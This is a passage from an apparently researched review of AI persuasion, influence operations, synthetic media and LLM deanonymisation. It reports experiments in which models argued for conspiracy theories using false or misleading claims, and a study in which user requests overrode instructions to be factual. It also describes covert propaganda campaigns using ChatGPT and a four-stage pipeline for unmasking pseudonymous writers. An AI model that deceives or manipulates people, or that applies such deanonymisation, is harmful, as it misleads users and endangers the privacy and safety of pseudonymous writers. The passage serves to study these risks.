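Costello and colleagues then told the standard model to always use accurate and truthful arguments, while still asking it to persuade. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell to 4.6 points, but it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where it did promote the theory, it was still about two thirds as effective as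 before.

Part of the remaining effect came from true but misleading statements. A chatbot can mention that an official met a suspect, leave out that the official met hundreds of people that week, and let the reader infer a connection. Checking claims one at a time would miss much of this. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points, and the model instructed to be truthful raised it by 5.1.

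In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models they could invent evidence but left the developers' safeguards in place. This table shows what happened in all four experiments when the researchers asked models to argue for a theory. It counts a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Conversations where it argued for the theory | Change in belief, in points | False claims |
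|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed it less afterward. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists this kind of request. The other three models complied, and each had a larger effect than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect, although the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Gemini or Grok. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots don't persuade people because of falsehoods, but the models also differ in many other ways.

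The truthfulness instruction works only if the person writing the model's instructions chooses to include it. A company can add it to a public chatbot, but a propagandist running an open-weight model can delete it. Even when a company controls the main instructions, a user may be able to get round them. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked for propaganda in the user's message. Their detection software classified 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. The software identifies manipulative writing, not false claims, so the two results don't conflict directly, but they show that a sentence of instructions is weak protection against a user who wants to misuse a model.

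Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, a new chatbot rebutted the false claims each person had heard. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the second experiment, the participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals dropped to 10%. But these conditions were unusually favourable, and people who read propaganda online get none of them. The correction came within minutes, nobody could skip it without leaving the study, it addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and it followed a written notice that the chatbot may have lied.

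Costello and colleagues also found that people were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post them. When chatbots argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued in favour, it rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps people hesitate to publicly support a claim they have only just started to believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs acquired from chatbots would spread less than the changes in private belief suggest.

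In the first experiment, participants who heard a chatbot argue for a theory rated its arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more collaborative than those who heard it argue against the theory. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found the opposite pattern, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer a chatbot that misleads them.

### From opinions to actions

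Propagandists often try to change opinions in order to get people to act, for example by voting, protesting or giving money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required participants to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A seven-minute conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a non-political topic.

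The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Telling a model to provide information was among the best ways to increase support for a petition. It was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't.

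Studies that measure only opinions may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot can help a campaign get its own supporters to act. But signing a petition is free and takes only a minute or two. Participants also gave more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition, though the increase averaged only eight pence in the experiment that measured it.

### What happens outside a survey

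Nearly all of these experiments paid people to read an article or talk with a chatbot. Outside a survey, people can scroll past, change the subject or close the window. Advertising shows how much this could matter. The campaign video in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment raised support for a tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, yet Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Votes are harder to change than opinions about tuition, but much of the gap probably comes from whether viewers have to give the message their attention.

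Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of eight weeks, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

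The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 21 and 1 percentage points, though the margin of error for the smaller shift includes zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of the topic. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and the share reached 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income partly because it relates to many everyday subjects, such as jobs and personal finances. A chatbot arguing about abortion or gun control would probably have had even fewer chances.

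The tenfold difference partly reflects how they measured the two effects. The figure of 0.034 averages over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including the 40% who never saw a mention of basic income. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057. They also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time they measured their effect. If the open conversation's effect faded as much in a month as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15. On these assumptions, the open conversation was still more than twice as effective.

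These adjustments help show how well a covert argument works once a user reads it. A propagandist cares more about the unadjusted figure, because the audience includes people who never read the argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument. On this evidence, that seems right for chatbots that people use for purposes other than politics. But the evidence comes from one experiment on one issue in one country, and participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to get paid. The experiment also doesn't cover people who go to a chatbot to ask about politics, who would give it a chance to argue at length.

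Most of the survey experiments left out competing messages as well. In a real election, a voter who hears a chatbot praise one candidate also hears from friends, newspapers and the other candidate's supporters. Rival messages might cancel each other out, or the side with the better chatbot might win. Costello and colleagues' corrections suggest that a strong reply can undo a false argument, but the reply came immediately afterwards and the original chatbot didn't argue back. The experiments also followed people for a month at most, if at all, so they can't show what years of contact with a persuasive chatbot would do.

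The surveys may understate the danger in one respect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. A propagandist's chatbot would presumably not disclose this, and people may be easier to persuade without a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a short general warning before a conversation with a model that tried to change their minds. The warning made the model less persuasive.

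### Pictures, video and voices

There is much less evidence on whether synthetic images, video or audio change beliefs. Most experiments on them measure whether people can tell synthetic material from real, not whether it changes their beliefs. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. Someone may also mistake a generated photograph of a flooded street for a real one without changing their view of climate policy.

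None of these experiments compares a claim made through a synthetic image with the same claim made in text, so it remains unclear which persuades more. The closest is Chen, Kalla and Le's comparison of a text chatbot with a video of a real person, in which the chatbot outperformed the video. But the chatbot could also respond to what people wrote, so the result doesn't separate the effect of text from that of conversation.

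People are generally poor at recognising synthetic material. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an earlier experiment in which 697 people from five English-speaking countries couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which is about synthetic evidence in court, cites a large 2024 cross-country study of images, audio and text in which participants often did no better than guessing and tended to judge AI-generated material as human-made.

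Generated faces have also fooled people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which people found generated faces more trustworthy than real ones. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that people have judged some generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than photographs of real people. Training may help a little, since participants in one 2025 experiment became more accurate after it. But cues that help people recognize one generator's images may not work on images from the next. In another 2025 study cited in *Can You Trust What You See?*, people were substantially worse at spotting generated photographs of landscapes and buildings when the images came from more advanced models.

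In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people each judged 36 video clips, half real and half AI-generated. They were right 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to assume that clips were AI-generated, and often mistook real clips of natural environments for synthetic ones. The older experiments mostly found the opposite tendency, to accept synthetic material as real.

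If this suspicion is common outside the laboratory, it could do more damage than one would expect from the 60% figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that people correctly identify 65% of synthetic clips and 55% of real ones, which gives 60% accuracy when half the clips are synthetic. If they then watched 1,000 clips online, of which only 100 were synthetic, they would correctly suspect 65 of the synthetic clips but also suspect 405 of the 900 real ones. About six in every seven clips they distrusted would be real.

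The evidence for such a loss of trust is still thin. *Synthetic Realities* had a small sample, and its participants had to label every clip as real or AI-generated, a task that encourages more suspicion than everyday viewing does. To measure trust in genuine material properly, researchers would need to track what people believe as they encounter real news footage over months or years.

Doubt about genuine material also gives dishonest people an excuse. A politician caught on tape can call the recording a deepfake, and the more synthetic audio people have heard about, the more plausible this sounds. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. The politician can benefit without making any synthetic material, as long as enough people decide they can't tell whether the recording is real.

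## What have influence campaigns done with these models?

Evidence on real campaigns is messier than evidence from survey experiments because the people who run the campaigns hide their methods. Researchers often learn about those methods only when somebody makes a mistake, such as publishing an article with the model's notes still in it.

### A propaganda site before and after

A mistake of that kind allowed an unusually direct comparison of a campaign with and without a language model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators invented its journalists. Most of its articles were ordinary news, probably to make the site look genuine when it ran a fabricated story. One such story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury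 yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story that Fox News or Russian state media had published that day, but the wording was original. One carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with notes about the tone the operators had asked for, such as cynicism about NATO. The operators also had the model score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

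Wack and colleagues downloaded nearly the whole site before it was exposed that December and compared 22,889 articles from April to November. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. They based the earlier level on the site's busier months, because including the two slower months just before the switch would have exaggerated the increase.

To measure the range of topics, they used software that finds 28 recurring topics in a collection of articles and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated every article's entropy,

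H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

where *p₁* is the share of the first topic, and so on. Entropy is zero when an article sticks to one topic and highest when it divides equally among all 28. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues interpret this as a more diverse site, but an average over individual articles really shows that each article mixed more topics, and a site can do that without covering more topics overall. Their other test gives clearer evidence that the subject matter changed. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns, and the average went from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained sizeable after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

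To test persuasiveness, they surveyed 880 US adults using 20 articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and people found the website equally credible either way.

The study covers one site and has no comparison site that didn't use a model, so the extra output may have come from new staff or a change of plans at the same time. Cheaper writing is an unlikely explanation, since copying an article costs less than having a model rewrite it. More likely, the model let the operators use articles they couldn't have copied, because the originals were in Russian or had the wrong slant.

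### Cases from OpenAI's reports

Most other case reports come from the companies that run the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including those run by scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, from Category 1 (activity on one platform with no sign of spreading) to Category 6.

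OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of accounts with ties to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and used ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. ChatGPT also wrote batches of English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One user made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The main user also used ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa.

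In one of these batches, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model and prompt produced both. A comparison of a few tweets can't show exactly how much the followers mattered, but it fits the argument that a propagandist's main problem is distribution.

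OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a campaign whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they complained on X that data centres were driving up household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. They used ChatGPT to write the comments, draw comic strips and add text to existing pictures. They also used it to help with code for logging in to several platforms automatically, and to polish work reports that discussed how to keep fake accounts active. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

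OpenAI has a stake in that case because it needs new data centres, and a report that links opposition to them with China may help it get them. But the report calls the debate legitimate, and its finding that the campaign failed to reach people does not support the idea that China created the opposition.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a more elaborate campaign, in which operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. They used ChatGPT to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and to write posts and replies for five platforms, telling it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. Little of the institute's website was written by AI. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some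 with the wrong author's name. The site credited one study of migration policy to an Australian food scientist. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Two campaigns in the February report spread further by getting articles onto real news websites. In one, a user, probably in Russia, wrote commentary on African politics that a Russian-speaking manager edited. Much of it appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found this byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The other campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its staff, including a contractor in Pakistan, had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions,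 but regional Argentine news sites seem to have published some of the articles.

OpenAI placed both campaigns at the low end of Category 4, above the Rybar network, despite Rybar's far larger following. The rating is based on where the articles appeared, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many people read them. Both groups also tried to hide the source of their text by removing long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. On one Ghanaian site, the edit left a garbled sentence.

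### Other tools and outside checks

Several groups combined models from different companies. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News, apparently run by a marketing company, had ChatGPT write video scripts, split them into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. Some of its videos had an AI-generated newsreader. Fifty of them on one YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them further.

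Outside investigators can correct a company's assessment of a campaign. OpenAI first placed Stop News in Category 3 because the campaign seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the campaign's rating to Category 2.

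Reports from different developers also help connect cases. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation. OpenAI linked it to people whose operation it had disrupted the year before, so losing access to one company's model had not stopped them.

Investigators without access to the operators' prompts have also found small audiences. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future studied Doppelganger, a Russian campaign whose articles were probably AI-generated, and told CyberScoop that posts promoting the articles got at most a handful of views each. But the same CyberScoop article says Microsoft's analysts reported that AI-generated images from Chinese propagandists had drawn more engagement from real users.

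### What developers can't see

One case in the February report shows that an influence campaign can go ahead without a developer's knowledge after its model refuses to help. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

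The user's other reports described what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". One claimed that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used thousands of fake accounts and had experimented with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they used these models, but it found hashtags, memes and a website that matched other parts of the reports. If the numbers are right, influence operations still need large staffs even with AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

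OpenAI learned all this because one person used ChatGPT to edit the reports. The posts OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its models. If the user had used an open-weight model for the reports too, OpenAI would have had no record of the operation. Developers' reports therefore provide little evidence of how common the use of open-weight models is.

Developers also see only part of the campaigns they do find. They can read the prompts, but they often can't tell how the text reached a social media account, or how many posts a platform removed before anyone counted the views. The Chinese user wrote that platforms took down almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi. Operators' own claims are unreliable, since someone writing a status report for a superior has reason to exaggerate.

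Even so, according to one of the user's reports, a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* recounts that, before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum ranked manipulated and falsified information as the greatest short-term threat facing the world and said AI-generated content would make it worse. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, reported that AI played no outsized role in that year's misinformation. Political campaigns were still wary of using AI, and the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

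American campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterm elections. In May, the project first counted 33 ads made at least partly with AI, on which campaigns had spent about $20 million. Its release that month, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, suggests this was around 1% of political ad spending to that point. By 11 October, the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

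These sums paid for showing the ads, not for making them, and they include ads in which AI played only a small part. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from a substitute for stock footage, such as a handshake, to an imitation of a real candidate. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. A group called Citizens for Sanity made six more AI ads mocking Talarico, which PolitiFact reported had been shown on Facebook about 1.4 million times by late June. Small organisations could afford the technology too. The Express Tribune (2026) describes three AI-generated attack ads from a Republican committee in one Virginia county.

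Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that, as of October, only 27% of the ads carried a disclaimer about their use of AI. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%. Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer, and only 30 states have some form of requirement. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame this patchwork of state laws for many of the missing disclaimers.

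Sponsors also spent more on the unlabelled ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a count from early September, found no disclaimer on 69% of the ads, which accounted for 78% of the spending. That works out at about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one.

The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer is probably higher. The researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for visible signs of AI. The first method finds only labelled ads, and all three could miss an unlabelled ad with convincing footage. The Wesleyan Media Project acknowledges that the spending total is an underestimate for the same reason. Closer attention to AI may explain some of the growth since 2024, but it could hardly explain a 3,000-fold increase.

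Few of these ads count as influence operations, because the advertisers mostly didn't hide who they were. Unlike the covert campaigns, they also had money to put their material in front of voters. But the spending figures don't show whether the ads changed any votes. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may absorb an ad's false claims even when they recognise it as AI-made. That is plausible, since people in the survey experiments changed their minds while knowing they were talking to an AI.

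### Are the fears overblown?

In 2023, the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They expected more false content to make little difference, because most people ignore what already exists and those who seek it out have plenty. They thought better-made content would add little, because crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them. They also argued that personalised content would be as hard to get in front of people as any other content, and that there was little evidence it was more persuasive.

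The cases since then mostly support them on the first two points. DC Weekly's output more than doubled, but its articles became no more persuasive, and tens of thousands of Chinese posts went almost unnoticed. But demand can rise suddenly. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, people wanted pictures before many genuine ones were available. *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the large amount of AI content that followed, including a video of crowds in Caracas that got a million views on X.

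The experiments described earlier found only small gains from tailoring a message, but larger ones from conversation. None of the influence campaigns above used a chatbot to argue with voters one at a time. Scammers already do something similar. OpenAI describes a group, probably in Cambodia, whose advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed them on to people who took their money. The group appeared to be handling hundreds of targets at once. A political campaign would still have to get people to start a conversation, which is harder without offering romance.

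Critics can reply that known cases are a biased sample, because careless operators are easier to catch. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are careless and 20 are skilful, and that investigators catch half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the skilful ones. They would know of 40 careless campaigns and two skilful ones. Skilful campaigns would make up 20% of all campaigns but less than 5% of the known cases.

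This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how many campaigns use AI. It is a weaker reason to think that covert campaigns are changing the opinions of millions, because a large audience is hard to hide. Platforms, journalists and rival campaigns all watch for material that spreads widely. They could more easily miss who was behind it, or that a model had written it, than the fact that it was spreading.

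Harassment is harder to fit into the argument, because it can succeed without an audience, and view counts, the usual measure of a campaign's success, would miss its effects. The Chinese user's reports described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, thousands of false complaints meant to get another dissident's account restricted, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a third. According to the reports, some targets posted less or stopped altogether. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, but it found that X had restricted one of the accounts named in the reports.

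## What can a model work out about people from their writing?

Harassing a dissident requires knowing who they are, and many people write under pseudonyms to hide their identity. Pseudonyms used to protect most of them fairly well, even when their posts were full of personal details, because an investigator needed hours of skilled work to piece those details together. Privacy researchers call this protection practical obscurity. The information is public, but using it takes more work than most targets are worth.

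### How clues combine

Attribute inference usually relies on several weak clues. Suppose an anonymous user of a cookery forum writes four posts over two years. In the first, they say the ginnel behind the house has flooded, using a word for an alley that is heard mainly in northern England. In the second, they complain about marking mock exams in January. In the third, they ask for packed-lunch ideas because their daughter starts school in September, and in the fourth, they mention carrying a euphonium home in the rain. None of the posts includes a name, town or employer, but a reader could guess that the writer is a secondary school teacher in northern England, probably in their thirties, who plays in a brass band.

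An LLM can make the same guess, because its training text covers where people say "ginnel" and which jobs involve mock exams. It can also read all of the person's posts in seconds, while a human reader might miss a detail like the euphonium.

Each clue rules out most of the people who are left. If the clues are independent, the number remaining is

N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where *N* is the population and each *f* is the share of people who fit one clue. With 60 million people and invented shares of 1/10, 1/100, 1/50 and 1/400, the number falls to 6 million, then 60,000, then 1,200, then three. Real clues overlap, so the true number is usually higher. People in northern England, for instance, are more likely than others to play in brass bands. A single misleading clue can also ruin the search. If the writer grew up in Leeds but now lives in Cardiff, all three of the remaining people are the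 wrong ones.

### How often the guesses are right

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of how well LLMs infer personal attributes from text. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles and recording up to eight facts about each person. GPT-4's first guess matched their records 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with 86.2% accuracy on location.

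These scores measure agreement with human readers, who may have been wrong about the writers. Staab and colleagues also used comments from forums where people were likely to discuss their lives, and kept only facts they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful reader could find, and is weak evidence about how well a model would do with users who reveal almost nothing.

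*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used better evidence, the age or sex that 208 Reddit users had stated in a tag beside their username. The researchers removed comments that disclosed these facts directly, then had GPT-4o infer them from the rest. Their system got 80.8% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right, though an age range counted as right if it included the true age. Staab and colleagues' simpler method, which puts a person's whole history into one prompt, did better overall (92.1% against 84.6%) but failed on seven users whose histories were too long. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

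Most of a person's posts contribute little to the guess, so someone who is careful in most of them can still reveal the answer in a few. The posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence typically made up about 3% of a user's history. Given only those posts, GPT-4o inferred the right answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of posts chosen at random.

Political views are harder to infer from posts about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on about 2,000 Reddit users whom they had classed as Republicans or Democrats from their activity in partisan forums. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall; on this task, random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect model 1. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it saw a user's comments from one non-political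 forum. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 it scored with political comments. Useful clues included references to Tesla and Taylor Swift. On Debate.org, a debating site, the same method scored only 0.69 on non-political subjects.

People's politics would be harder to infer in a real population. Half of the Reddit users in Lee and colleagues' study were Republicans and half were Democrats, and all had won approval from fellow partisans for their comments. The model didn't have to classify people with mixed views or no interest in politics.

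Another way to check a model's guesses is to ask the people they are about. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 participants gave a system's inferences about them an average rating of 4.73 out of 5. The group was small, and people often accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. People are also poor at predicting what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged which snippets of text would reveal personal facts and did little better than chance.

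### From a profile to a name

Deanonymising a writer requires both inferring details about them, such as that they are a teacher who plays the euphonium, and matching those details to a real person. Older methods could do this matching on a large scale only with structured data. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Ordinary posts don't have separate fields for films, scores and dates that can be compared in this way.

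Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a method that works on ordinary posts. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** An LLM reads a person's posts and summarises the details that might identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and passing remarks.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's.
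3. **Reason.** An LLM compares the target with a shortlist of candidates and picks the best match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the matches by how likely they are to be right, for example by using the LLM's stated confidence, and discards the doubtful ones. A stricter cut-off produces fewer wrong matches but also misses more of the right ones.

The researchers tested this on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, which means roughly 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. A version of the Netflix method, adapted to compare details such as employers and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%, or about one person. Extraction and search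 alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the third stage.

In a separate experiment, an agent with web search tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from summaries with direct identifiers removed, without a fixed list of candidates. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

How much someone writes makes a large difference to how easily their comments can be matched across forums. When Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

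### Why hidden users are harder to find

The researchers needed known answers to score these tests, so they chose Hacker News users who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. These users have little reason to hide their employer, city or career history, and much of this information remains after the link and name are deleted. A whistleblower would leave out or change many of these details. The researchers' other tests, which split one account's posts into two halves, have a different weakness, because people may write more consistently in one account than across two they want to keep separate.

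Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated recall for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real cases, since an attacker has no reason to make more mistakes about ordinary profiles. Even if they are right, lower recall would reduce precision. If truly hidden users were ten times harder to identify, so that the agent named 23 people correctly instead of 226 but still named 25 wrongly, fewer than half of its answers would be correct. Under the same assumption, the LinkedIn matching would still have a precision of 90%, with 45 correct matches and five wrong ones.

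In most of the tests, every target had a match. The researchers estimated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Among a million targets, that would mean finding nine of the 100 matches while giving only one wrong answer. The estimate is shaky because the researchers measured wrong answers on just 5,000 targets without a match, far too few to detect an error rate of one in a million.

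The researchers' most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent examined 33 interviews and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, but couldn't be certain. *AgentDoxx* (2026) also covers agents that re-identify people from anonymised text by searching the web.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer provide meaningful protection. The evidence for this is strongest for people who write a lot about their work and lives under one username, and much weaker for people who take care to hide their identity. But an attacker can do harm even with a low success rate. An employer who wants to punish anonymous critics could pay a few thousand dollars to have an agent investigate 1,000 accounts, and might be satisfied with 50 names.

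Once the attacker has a name, an agent can quickly find out more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using GPT-4o, it found an average of 70 details per person in about five minutes. Of these, 92% were correct, which left five or six false statements in each profile. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only 15 details, all of them correct. The agent would probably find less about most other people, because academics leave unusually detailed public records.

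### Links nobody asked for

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used the Netflix data to test whether a general-purpose agent could replace a method designed by specialists. They gave the agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one of them, with the dates and some of the scores altered. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, or 60.2% when the researchers let that method tolerate larger differences in dates. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, all of them reached at least 97%.

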